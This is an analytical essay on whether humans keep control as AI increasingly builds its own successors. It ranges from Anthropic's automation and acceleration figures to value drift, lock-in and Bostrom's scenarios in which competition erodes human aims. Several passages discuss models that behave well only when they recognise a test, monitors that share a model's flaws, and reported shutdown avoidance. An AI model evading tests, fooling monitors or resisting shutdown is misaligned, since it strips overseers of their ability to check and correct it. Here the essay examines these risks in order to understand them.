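A couple who want a new house can leave the drawings to an architect and the bricklaying to builders and still control the project. They lose that control if they can't tell whether the house is the one they asked for, or if the only surveyor they can consult works for the builder.

To remain in control of AI, people have to set the aims and do enough of the judging to find out whether the next generation follows them. AI can help them judge, but they need some way of checking that does not rely entirely on that AI. They also need to be able to stop if the result is bad. If they rely on AI for all their information and approve whatever it proposes, they set the aims in name only.

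Delegating proposals to an AI is safer, though it still gives the AI some influence. An AI that considers a thousand ideas and presents three has already made most of the choice, but people with good judgment can notice that the three are poor and ask for others. The levels also overlap in practice. For example, if a company's stated aim is to make its model "more helpful", whoever writes the test of helpfulness largely decides what the aim is.

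### What AI already does

AI has taken over implementing designs faster than other parts of the work. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure covers production code that Anthropic could trace to Claude. The company's leaders have put the share at 90 percent or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

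The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it measures quantity, not quality. Thomas Kwa of METR examined what the increase means for research and concluded that, if a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output (Kwa 2026). Others at METR disagree. Claude checked Kwa's mathematics and no second person did, so even this estimate relied partly on an AI's judgment.

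AI has also begun to propose designs. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: roughly, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when it learned from correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

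Anthropic also compared Claude's judgment with that of its researchers. It found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It chose the model's step 51 percent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 percent of the time for the best model of April 2026. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, it chose the models' steps only about 20 percent of the time. If one in five of a researcher's choices were wrong turns and the rest were strong, the April model would do better than the researcher about 29 percent of the time, so it could help researchers but would be a poor replacement for them.

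In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads". Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share was 26 percent in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The term "leads" comes from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which splits AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works with little or no human involvement. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and combines the parts. At level 4, AI "leads", completing most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves. More than 90 percent of Anthropic's research was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

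"Leads" is therefore a weaker word here than it sounds. A foreman leads the building of a house in this sense, although the owners asked for the house and can refuse to accept it. The ratings are also uncertain, and Epoch AI calls its own quite subjective. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from its July records into a hierarchy of 542 categories, then had Claude investigate how its staff did the work and a separate Claude model assign the levels. The rise from 1 to 26 percent may also look more sudden than the underlying change. If a lot of work was just short of level 4 in February, a modest improvement would have raised much of it to level 4 at about the same time.

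The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI also hopes to build an AI that does research, with a target of March 2028, and claims to be "making strong progress". This target doesn't show what OpenAI's models do now.

In an independent test in November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on its own real work. According to its *Our latest work*, none met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its index of general capability.

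AI nevertheless already does some of the judging. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed code changes before they are merged. When the company tested the reviewer on old code, it found that reviewing every change this way would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. There is pressure to delegate more, because if engineers produce eight times as much code, people need eight times as long to read it with the same care. Anthropic says human review has already become a bottleneck.

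People still set the aims, and how they divide computing power gives some idea of what those aims are. About 6 percent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research in one week in July went to safety, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. For research that AI itself carried out, the share was 12 percent. Anthropic considers these figures conservative because it counted work as capability work if it served safety and capability equally.

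### Whether AI has doubled the pace

Delegation matters more if it speeds up progress, because people then have less time to judge each generation before the next arrives. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets this threshold when its models' overall capabilities are improving, or it expects them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Automated research, rather than more computing power, must also be a plausible cause of the faster improvement.

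In September 2026 Anthropic found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI. It did estimate a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor.)

In November, after eleven weeks of examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated that the company's models had been improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was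 low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

These findings conflict less than they seem. METR had results from models that finished training as late as September or October, and its interval includes values well below 2. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI, though with great uncertainty. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and by itself would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times. The comparison also depends on the starting point, and METR acknowledged that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, while Anthropic told investors that it "may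 imminently meet" it.

Anthropic's staff gave a much higher estimate. In informal polls, those using its most capable internal model said it made them about twelve times as productive on average. People tend to overestimate such gains, but a twelvefold gain in some tasks is compatible with a doubling overall. If AI made half of the work twelve times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the whole would go only about 1.8 times as fast, an effect known as Amdahl's law. The slow half would then take up more than 90 percent of the time, so a company trying to move faster would have a strong reason to automate that too.

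The acceleration so far comes mostly from people using AI as an assistant. METR concluded, in a report quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". METR found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would slow progress within twelve months. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This assumes that Good's generations keep getting shorter, which one year of data from one company cannot establish. METR also warned that its figures cover well-specified tasks, on which progress may be faster than on others.

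Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic, whose chief executive had called in September for AI development to slow down, raised the fair concern that publishing the evidence could help other developers go faster. But *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that the public learns about automated AI research almost entirely from what companies choose to release, and describes those releases as patchy. Even if people inside a company still do the judging, everyone else may have to take their word for it.

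### Losing control without a revolt

Many accounts of how people might lose control of AI involve a system that turns against them. The usual explanation is instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any final goal gives an AI reason to protect itself and acquire resources. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which has reason to avoid being switched off because it could not then fetch the coffee.

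Preston Estep, of the Mind First Foundation, thinks this theory fits current AI badly. Language models have no fixed final goal, only the passing goals of millions of users, and he regards their reported attempts to avoid being switched off as imitations of human behaviour in their training text. But AI companies already pursue the same instrumental goals on their models' behalf. They guard the models against theft and sabotage, stop competitors from copying them, improve their abilities, and keep buying more chips and electricity for them. The companies do this to make money or stay ahead of rivals, whether or not the models want it.

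Estep's "instrumental succession" happens as companies hand these tasks to the AI. He compares it to a self-driving car that also has a steering wheel and pedals. At first a person does all the driving and the car learns from every action. The car gradually takes over, until the person's controls no longer do anything. On this account, people give up control in pieces, each time for a sensible reason, so nobody can point to a day when AI seized it.

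Delegating a task does not necessarily transfer a motive, which is a problem for the theory. A museum that installs sprinklers has delegated fire protection to them, but the sprinklers have not acquired a wish to protect anything, and the museum can replace them. Estep criticizes instrumental convergence for lacking a clear mechanism by which an AI would develop such drives, but his own explanation, that AI inherits them through training, company practice and gradual delegation, is not much more specific. He relies on Anthropic's 80 percent figure as evidence of the trend, but that figure is about writing code, and an AI could write all of a company's code while people still made every decision about aims.

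His account is more convincing about how people might lose the power to stop, which could happen even if the AI didn't want anything. He asks whether an AI's controllers would still want to shut it down once it ran critical infrastructure. If a hospital had let its AI manage drugs, staff and operating theatres for ten years, and nobody remembered how to do it by hand, the hospital could still switch the AI off, but not safely, because patients might die. Butler feared a similar dependence on machines.

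Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar loss across a whole society in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They observe that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People can strike, refuse to buy, emigrate or vote, which eventually hurts rulers who ignore them. If AI does the work, fights the wars and produces the films and the arguments, those institutions can carry on without most people's cooperation, and the pressure to look after people weakens.

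The losses can also reinforce one another. Suppose a government gets most of its revenue from taxing a few AI companies. It then has more reason to please those companies than to please its citizens. The companies can pay for AI-made media that persuade citizens to accept the arrangement, and the citizens, who have lost their jobs, have little bargaining power left. All of this could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked, whereas in Estep's account the AI itself takes over the decisions.

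A serious objection to this argument is that people can have power without being useful. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in many democracies are afraid to offend them, and shareholders can control a company they have never worked for. If people could still vote and still owned the AI systems, and the systems were obedient, people could use them to protect their voting and ownership rights, and could ask for warnings when their influence was slipping. Kulveit and colleagues need to explain why people with such capable help would let themselves lose influence.

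Their best reply is that property and voting rights need courts, police and officials to enforce them, and these institutions would also stop depending on ordinary people. Pensioners also have working relatives, and younger voters expect to retire one day. Governments funded by oil can often ignore the public, which is some evidence for their view. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. So people lose an important protection when they are no longer economically useful, but strong institutions may survive that loss if they are already in place.

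### What testing can rule out

People who want to keep judging AI systems for themselves mostly rely on tests. Müller and colleagues call such tests "phenotypic" because they examine what a system does, as a breeder looks at an animal without reading its genes. The number of tests limits what testers can rule out, however clever they are.

Suppose a model fails catastrophically in a fraction *p* of its uses, at random. The chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate consistent with a clean record at 95 percent confidence, which is about 3/*n* for large *n*. After 10,000 tests without a failure, testers can rule out only failure rates above about 0.03 percent. At that rate, a model used a billion times would fail catastrophically about 300,000 times.

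The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the tests can't show that. Lowering the limit to one failure in a billion uses would take three billion tests without a failure. The calculation also assumes that tests resemble real use. If a model can recognize a test and behaves well only then, more tests of the same kind will not help. Since every copy of a model has the same flaws, one unusual event, such as a stock market crash, could cause thousands of failures in an afternoon.

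The limit is more worrying when models help build their successors. Anthropic acknowledges that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound, becoming more frequent and harder to understand. If a flaw appeared in one use in a million and tripled in frequency with each generation, it would stay below the 0.03 percent limit for five more generations. By the time 10,000 tests could reliably reveal it, the flawed models would have helped design six generations.

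Developers can also use AI to inspect AI while it works. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, and Mint reports that an automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect. It blocked about 21,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or one in 47,000. A second system checked transcripts afterwards and flagged about 100,000 a week for further automated review, of which about 50 went to a person. No human staff could read that much, and a monitor that checks every action can catch a failure too rare to have appeared in any test.

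Developers cannot tell from the number of blocked actions how many bad ones got through. They can estimate this by planting bad actions and counting how many the monitor catches. The same arithmetic applies to the monitor, so one that catches all of 10,000 planted actions could still miss 0.03 percent of bad actions. At that rate, it would reduce the 300,000 failures in the example of a billion uses to about 90.

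That figure holds only if the monitor catches real failures at least as reliably as planted ones. If the monitor and the model are versions of the same AI, whatever causes the model to make a mistake may also cause the monitor to overlook it, and in the worst case the monitor would miss all 300,000. Examining a model's internal workings might reveal flaws that don't show in its behavior, but people would probably need AI to interpret the billions of numbers involved. Developers can make the monitor more independent by using a rival company's model, or an older one that people have studied for longer, though an older model may not be able to interpret what a newer one is doing.

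## Whose aims the successors would inherit

Even with a perfect monitor, developers could learn only whether a new model had the aims they intended. They would still have chosen those aims for a successor that had no say, and perhaps for everyone who came after it.

### Lewis's Conditioners

C. S. Lewis, a literary scholar and Christian writer, gave three lectures in 1943 that were published as *The Abolition of Man* (1944). In the last lecture, he argues against the idea that humanity as a whole gains power when it conquers nature. People can fly only if an airline agrees to sell them a ticket, he argues, and aeroplanes can also be used to bomb them. The wireless carries propaganda, and contraception lets the living decide who will exist later. Lewis concludes that what people call man's power over nature is really "a power exercised by some men over other men with Nature as its instrument".

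Each generation has power over later ones because it shapes them, though they resist some of what it leaves them. Lewis imagines an age that can make its descendants whatever it wants through eugenics, conditioning before birth, and an education based on perfect psychology. Everyone born afterwards would be weaker, even with wonderful machines, because that age would have already decided how they would use the machines. Only a few hundred people in that age, whom Lewis calls the Conditioners, would make these choices.

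Earlier teachers passed on standards that they believed applied to themselves as well. Lewis calls these standards, the common core of traditional morality, the Tao (Chinese for "the Way") and considers them objectively true. The Conditioners see conscience as just another natural process that they know how to produce. Lewis argues that they can't appeal to duty when deciding whether to give people a sense of duty, because they would be assuming what they have to decide. Nor can they appeal to concern for the species, since they must also decide whether that concern should continue. Once they have explained away every motive based on a belief about what is right, they are left with mere impulses, such as the urge to scratch an itch. Lewis concludes that their choices will then depend on heredity, digestion and the weather, so nature will control the Conditioners and, through them, everyone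 else.

Lewis overstates the link between power over nature and power over people. Smallpox eradication freed later generations from a disease without determining how they would live. He is more convincing about techniques that act on minds or that a few suppliers control, as a few companies control the most capable AI models.

His claim that one generation could dominate all later ones also holds only if that generation makes the later ones unwilling or unable to revise its work. Otherwise, if people in one century edit their children's genes, people in the next can reverse the edits with the same tools or better ones. In a 2024 essay on Lewis, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that AI could give people now alive roughly this power over later generations. He adds that even a worldwide democratic decision would include only a tiny share of the people it affected.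 If the population stayed at eight billion for a million years and everyone lived to 80, about 100 trillion people would live in that time, and fewer than one in ten thousand of them would be alive today.

The weakest step in Lewis's argument is the one from doubting objective values to acting on mere impulse. Carlsmith replies that people can judge their values by those same values. If someone offered to make them love rocks and cruelty instead of joy and beauty, they could refuse because the world would then have less joy and beauty. Lewis would object that this uses the values in question to judge themselves. But everyone has to judge by some values, and learning where those values came from doesn't remove them. A mother who reads that hormones helped her bond with her baby doesn't usually stop loving the baby.

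One of Lewis's own examples counts against his argument. He would rather play cards with a man who was sceptical about ethics, but brought up to believe that a gentleman does not cheat, than with a faultless moral philosopher raised among card sharps. If upbringing can keep a sceptic honest at cards, it might also keep the Conditioners decent. But it would protect the rest of us only while they left their own characters alone, and they would be able to rewrite their own consciences as well as other people's.

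### Parents, schools and revision from within

Parents and schools already shape their successors, and few people think this makes them tyrants. Lewis gives two reasons why the Conditioners would be different. First, earlier educators mostly failed to carry out their plans. Lewis is grateful for this, and cites Locke, who wanted children to have leaky shoes and no turn for poetry. Second, earlier educators believed what they taught. Lewis compares a Roman father who told his son that it was sweet to die for his country to an old bird teaching a young one to fly. He compares a teacher who thinks the sentiment baseless but useful to a poultry-keeper, who raises birds for purposes they know nothing about.

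Sincerity is a poor test of whether it is acceptable to shape someone's values, because a father can sincerely teach his son to hate the neighbours. Carlsmith pays more attention to method, including whether people agree to the influence, understand it and can walk away, and whether it comes as an argument they can answer or a direct alteration of their brain. He thinks these distinctions matter whether or not an objective morality exists, since even an objective morality, or Tao, might forbid people to impose it by force.

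Method gives less guidance with very young children, who have no settled values to consult. Carlsmith describes a child as somewhere between a lump of clay and a fully formed agent. Parents deciding whether to teach sharing can't first find out whether their two-year-old truly values selfishness, because there may be no answer yet. If they teach nothing, playmates, advertisers and chance will shape the child's values instead. Whoever creates a new kind of mind likewise has to give it some starting values or leave them to chance.

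The philosopher Jonathan Glover defended deliberate choice long before it was practical. In *What Sort of People Should There Be?*, Glover (1984) examined the main objections to genetic improvement and found none that ruled it out in principle. He wanted people to debate it as they debate nuclear power, weighing large possible benefits against serious problems and the risk of disaster. According to the chapter *The problem of direction*, he hoped to open up kinds of development that people would otherwise never have, not to remake humanity to a blueprint. The chapter criticizes him for writing as if the changes would be no greater than those due to new forms of transport.

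Glover's method also shows how people can revise their values by drawing on values they already hold. He described possible futures that separate values which normally go together, then asked readers which ones mattered. On his website, Glover writes that he hoped readers would agree with him but expected many to disagree. Suppose a couple believe they want only happiness for their child, and someone offers them a drug that would keep the child contented for life but unable to care about anybody. If they refuse, they have discovered, by consulting their existing values, that they wanted more than happiness.

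Lewis allows for this kind of revision. He compares a legitimate moral reformer to a great poet, who changes a language from within, unlike a theorist who would rewrite its spelling for commercial convenience. Such a reformer shows that a rule conflicts with another that its defenders consider more fundamental. Opponents of slavery did this when they asked slaveholders who professed the Golden Rule whether they would like to be slaves. But Lewis thinks that nobody can make a radically new judgement of value.

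In *Human Genetic Enhancements*, Bostrom goes further. He suggests that, given our present dispositions, some features of posthuman life may already be values for us, even though we can't yet appreciate them or even want to want them. Someone who has never heard music might, in the same way, be disposed to love Bach. The idea is risky in practice because designers could defend almost any change by predicting that the changed person would be glad of it, and then make that prediction come true.

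### Whether the designed can be equals

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas thinks genetic design differs from upbringing in a way that Glover's approach misses. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), he argues that teenagers can look back on their upbringing, reject parts of it and quarrel with their parents about it. A girl whose parents chose her genes to make her a mathematician can't reject their choice in this way. She may find it hard to see herself as the author of her own life, or to feel equal to people who made a decision about her that she can never undo or make about them. Habermas exempts the prevention of serious disease, because parents can reasonably assume the child would have agreed to it.

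The best reply is that people don't choose their own genes either, and they can't argue with the chance that determines them. Carlsmith makes a similar point about freedom. He imagines creating Bob, who loves joy, instead of Alice, who wants only paperclips, because Bob will use a powerful machine to spread joy. Bob reasons and chooses as freely as anyone else, even though his maker knew what he would choose. A woman who learned that a powerful being had created her for its own purposes would be just as able as before to quit her job. Her claim to equal treatment would not change either, if it rests on what she can think, feel and do.

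This reply does not make every kind of design acceptable. In *Brave New World* (1932), by Julian Huxley's brother Aldous, the rulers produce castes of people who are content with their place. These people are mostly glad to exist, as Bob is, but their makers have removed most of their capacity to object. Carlsmith raises a similar problem with the example of a dictator who fills the future with happy, loyal copies of himself. Designed people can be their designers' equals only if they are able to disagree with them and the designers give up power over them.

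Parents who choose a child's genes normally cannot change those genes after birth, but AI developers keep much more control. Training repeatedly alters a model's internal settings, so partway through, a developer may be changing an existing Alice who would rather stay as she is, not just choosing to create Bob instead of her. Nobody knows whether any current model has interests that matter morally, but Carlsmith thinks that if one did, its developers would have to ask whether they were brainwashing it. He allows for defence, and would consider it permissible to fire a dart that made a Nazi permanently kind if that were the only way to stop the Nazi from shooting children. He would think very differently about firing one at a law-abiding neighbour who liked to stack boxes of paperclips.

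### The wish for mastery

Michael Sandel's objection would apply even if the people being designed had no complaint. In *The Case against Perfection* (2007), he objects to the designers' drive to mastery, which he thinks leaves too little room for gratitude for what people did not make. Good parents, in his view, help their children to grow but also accept them as they come. Parents who could choose a child's talents would become responsible for them, and others might blame the parents for not choosing better. Successful people who regarded their abilities as achievements rather than luck might also feel less obliged to help those who had done badly. Sandel supports medicine because he thinks healing restores natural human functions rather than overriding them.

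The philosopher Frances Kamm replied that people who seek control usually want it as a means to something else. Parents who want their daughter to have a good memory need not love control for its own sake. Even if they did, their motive would not show that the act was wrong, just as a surgeon who operates for glory may still be right to operate.

Sandel could answer that he worries about habits that spread through a whole society, and that one couple's innocent motives cannot rule these out. This is a good reason for designers to leave room for the unplanned, but a weaker reason to give up design altogether. Carlsmith points out that unguided nature also produced parasitic wasps, smallpox and dementia. And if some people stop trying to influence the future, others may continue.

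### How aims drift

Designers' aims may change gradually across generations, which is called value drift, though Lewis feared they would last for ever. If each generation passes on 95 percent of its aims unchanged, about 90 percent of the original aims remain after two generations (0.95²) and about 36 percent after 20 (0.95²⁰). Twenty human generations of 28 years each would take 560 years. Twenty generations of AI models would take ten years if models replaced one another every six months and each helped to set the aims of the next. To keep 95 percent of the original aims after 20 generations, each generation would have to pass on about 99.74 percent of its aims.

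The calculation assumes that lost aims never return, but people can rediscover them by reading old books or facing many of the same problems as their ancestors. If each generation also recovered 5 percent of whatever was missing, about 56 percent of the original aims would remain after 20 generations, and the share would never fall below half. The calculation also treats every change as a loss, although some of the missing aims might be bad, such as keeping slaves.

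The aims of advanced minds could drift even if the minds were copied exactly. Bostrom expects that such minds could use error-correcting codes to make copying mistakes negligible. But they would also learn, acquire new abilities and influence one another, and he doubts that anyone could foresee all the effects on their aims. A population could keep its aims over very long periods only if at least as many minds adopted them as abandoned them. Competition could make this harder by favouring minds with other aims.

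An agent judges a proposed change by the aims it has now, so it has reason to resist any change that would make it work against them. It may still accept a small change. A nurse who could turn down her distress at her patients' pain by up to ten notches would refuse to turn it down by all ten, because she cares about her patients and would then calmly ignore people in agony. But she might turn it down by one notch, since she would treat them almost exactly as before and sleep a little better.

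Suppose each notch gives her 2 points' worth of better sleep. The harm, judged by her standards when she decides, is the square of the number of notches she adds at once. It grows this way because a slight change in feeling affects hardly any of her decisions, while a large one affects most of them. Ten notches at once would bring 20 points of benefit and 100 of harm, so she refuses. One notch brings 2 points of benefit and 1 of harm, so she accepts it. The next evening she judges a second notch by her slightly altered standards and gets the same result. After ten evenings she has made the whole change she refused to make at once.

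Sotala's *Technology will destroy human nature* describes a similar gradual change. On a bad day, someone alters their brain to feel just a little better all the time. Permanent bliss then seems less unappealing, so they alter their brain a little more. Someone who foresaw the later changes might refuse the first. Successive generations would find this harder, because each decides on only one step and nobody lives through them all.

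Bostrom briefly suggests "safety pacts" as a remedy. Before changing herself, the nurse would give people she trusted the power to reverse the change if they believed she would not have approved of its effects on her beforehand. An upload (a human mind running on a computer) could appoint a copy of itself to oversee the change, with the power to undo it within a set period. To prevent a gradual slide, the overseer would have to compare each new version with the original, because someone who compared the nurse only with her previous version would approve all ten notches.

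An unchanged overseer might eventually become unable to understand a much cleverer mind, while the values of an overseer with the same upgrades might change in the same way as that mind's. Pacts would also protect bad aims. A slaveholder in 1750 who could reverse changes in his values might have undone his conversion to abolitionism. Bostrom proposed the pacts for people who change themselves and can agree to the terms. Using them to control descendants would be much harder to justify, because the descendants would not have agreed to them.

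### How aims could become permanent

The opposite danger is value lock-in, when a set of values becomes so fixed that later generations cannot revise it. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill gives ancient China as a partial precedent. Many schools of thought competed there until the state of Qin conquered its rivals in 221 BC and imposed Legalism, a harsh doctrine of state power. The Qin dynasty soon fell, and under the Han dynasty that followed, Confucianism became the official philosophy and remained highly influential for about two thousand years. MacAskill compares present-day society to molten glass, which people can still shape but which may set.

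So far, no set of values has become permanent, because rulers die, states fall and children disagree with their parents. AI could weaken all three causes of change. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that can do any mental work that people can. In *AGI and lock in*, a 2022 summary of their longer paper *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it technologically feasible to preserve detailed values perfectly far into the future. They add that institutions relying on AGI could then pursue those values competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

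A written constitution can't do this, because its words may stay the same while the judges who interpret them change. With AI, a government could preserve the judge as well. Digital records can also preserve aims far more reliably than upbringing can. Suppose ten computers in different places hold copies of an AI's aims, and each copy has a 1 percent chance of damage in any year. At the end of each year, the system uses intact copies to repair the damaged ones. It loses the aims only if all ten copies fail in the same year, which has a probability of 0.01¹⁰, or one in 100 billion billion. Over a trillion years, the chance of losing them would be about one in 100 million.

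These odds assume that the copies fail independently, but a war or a shared software fault could destroy them all at once. The system would also have to apply its aims to situations that its founders never imagined. It would govern badly if it could not learn, but learning might make its aims drift unless it kept checking them against the stored original. It would also need enough power to defeat any challenger, which is why a singleton, a world order with one highest decision-making power, is a likely cause of lock-in. So lock-in may be feasible in principle without being easy or likely. But if it is feasible, one generation could prevent all later ones from revising its work, which is the assumption missing from Lewis's argument.

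Anyone who designs successors therefore faces a dilemma. Preserving aims exactly prevents moral correction. If slaveholders had been able to lock in their values in 1750, no later argument could have changed them. Leaving aims open allows correction, but it also allows them to fade, as the nurse's concern for her patients did, and each generation may mistake the change for progress because it judges by its own standards. Bostrom thinks it may be impossible to prevent all unwanted aims from arising without a completely static society that bans experiment and enhancement, and he considers such a "fossilized world" undesirable in itself.

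A compromise would be to fix as few aims as possible and protect the means by which people discover their mistakes, such as free argument and the right to live differently. MacAskill favours keeping options open for a long period of reflection, and Carlsmith wants humanity to become far wiser before it makes any irrevocable choice. This doesn't entirely remove the dilemma, because a commitment to free argument is an aim that could also drift. But people who can still argue can correct their other mistakes, which they could not do if they had locked in the wrong values. The case for waiting is therefore strong, provided that nobody less patient locks in their own values first.

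## What competition would select for

Designers could give their successors excellent aims and still see those aims disappear. If some successors earn more or copy themselves faster than others, they will make up a growing share of the population, whatever anyone intended. In 2004 Bostrom described two ways this might end badly. He argued that nobody has strong reason either to expect competition to lead to such outcomes or to rule them out.

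### Nobody home, or nobody with a free evening

Both scenarios begin with mind uploading. Technicians would freeze a brain, cut it into thin slices and scan each slice finely enough to show the neurons, their connections and the strength of each connection. Software would combine the scans into a three-dimensional map, and a very powerful computer would run a model of the network. If the model was accurate enough, the upload would think and behave much as the person had. Nobody can yet do this with a human brain, and philosophers disagree about whether an upload would be conscious. Bostrom assumes it could be and sees no fundamental moral difference between neurons and silicon.

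In the first scenario, uploads gradually outsource their mental functions. To do its accounts, an upload rents an arithmetic module for a few seconds instead of maintaining its own arithmetic. Later it pays for a language module to put its thoughts into words, and eventually for an executive module that scans its goals and makes its personal decisions. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more customers, so they spread. Some uploads prefer to do everything themselves, but they get less done and are gradually outcompeted. Eventually the economy may contain modules, and combinations of them far cleverer than any person, but no one who feels anything. Bostrom compares these combinations to corporations, which most people think have no feelings beyond those of their staff. A world of corporations without staff could be immensely rich, but "there would be nobody there to benefit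 from it".

Using a calculator doesn't make anyone less conscious, so competition would eliminate consciousness only if it broke minds into pieces too small or too strange to be conscious. It might not go that far, for a reason the economist Ronald Coase gave in 1937. Firms do much of their own work instead of buying every service on the market because finding a supplier and agreeing terms takes time and money. Similarly, a novelist could hire someone to write the dialogue, but explaining the characters might take longer than writing it. Bostrom, who cites Coase, accepts that the most efficient bundle of modules might be about the size of a human mind. But he sees no reason to be confident of this, since human minds may be the best arrangement only for brains that can't copy a skill from one another or exchange detailed signals. Nobody knows which mental functions consciousness depends on,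 so we can't tell whether an efficient bundle would include them.

Sotala compares the process to one of Spiegelman's experiments with RNA. Spiegelman gave RNA from a virus everything it needed for copying, and repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh supply. Outside the laboratory, the RNA also had to carry instructions for such things as the virus's protein coat. It didn't need these instructions in the dish, so shorter strands, which copied faster, took over. After 74 generations, a strand of 4,500 units had shrunk to 220. The comparison is good but limited, because an upload, unlike RNA, could foresee what it was about to lose.

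In Bostrom's second scenario, the workers stay conscious but have no time for anything except work. People value humour, love, games, art and friendship for their own sake, and the inclinations behind them helped our ancestors leave descendants. But in a future economy, the fittest way of life might be non-stop drudgery, aimed at "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Suppose one upload works 24 hours a day and another spends two of those hours with friends. If both spend all their earnings on copies of themselves, the first can afford 24 copies for every 22 of the second. After 50 generations, the first upload's descendants will outnumber the second's by nearly 80 to one.

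This assumes that friendship doesn't improve the quality of the work. Among humans, friendship and sleep probably both improve it a good deal. But that depends on how human brains work, and someone could edit an upload until it no longer needed either.

### Why the present is a poor guide

There is little sign of such pressure today. People in rich countries spend much of their time on things that do nothing for their reproductive fitness, and their incomes have risen for two centuries. Bostrom thinks this is temporary. Human desires are poorly matched to what increases fitness today, as contraception shows, and human bodies reproduce slowly. Even a couple who wanted as many descendants as possible could have only about one child a year, and each child would take about fifteen years to grow up. The economy could therefore grow faster than the population, which raised average income.

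Copying removes these limits. An upload that copied itself once a day, and whose copies did the same, would number about a billion after 30 days. No economy grows that fast, so a government that guaranteed every copy a minimum income would soon go bankrupt. Bostrom points out that even settling space in every direction at the speed of light wouldn't help for long, because the supply of new resources would still grow more slowly than the number of copies. Unless something else limited copying, incomes would fall until most uploads couldn't afford another copy. Malthus predicted much the same for the English poor and was wrong about the next two hundred years, which Bostrom attributes to circumstances that uploading would end.

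Even if only a few people were happy to copy themselves without limit, their copies would soon be the majority.

Competition has overridden people's wishes on this scale before. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives the example of farming. Farmers got more food from the same area of land than hunter-gatherers did, so they outnumbered hunter-gatherers when the two fought over territory. Over thousands of years, the hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming. Yet the early farmers were worse fed and had more disease. Jared Diamond called agriculture the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi objects that it wasn't really a mistake, since nobody had chosen it for humanity.

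Assadi also considers evidence that countries can get by with uncompetitive choices. Many restrict nuclear power more tightly than coal or gas, although it is generally safer and could make them more competitive, and they have not lost out to bolder rivals. He suggests two reasons why this freedom may not last. First, countries can afford costly choices while they are far above subsistence, but income per person cannot rise forever if a given stock of resources can yield only so much wealth. Second, technology has changed so fast that no set of habits has had time to win before conditions changed again. If technology eventually stopped improving, selection among institutions would have enough time to take effect. Both points are about the distant future, and neither shows that competition would then be fierce, but they do explain why the last two centuries are weak evidence of what competition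 would eventually select for.

A more hopeful possibility is that competition would preserve play and art. They have already survived a great deal of natural selection, perhaps because they signal qualities that are hard to see directly. A peacock must be healthy to survive with an enormous tail, so peahens prefer large tails. Wit and dancing may have spread among humans for similar reasons, and could remain useful to minds that need to impress one another.

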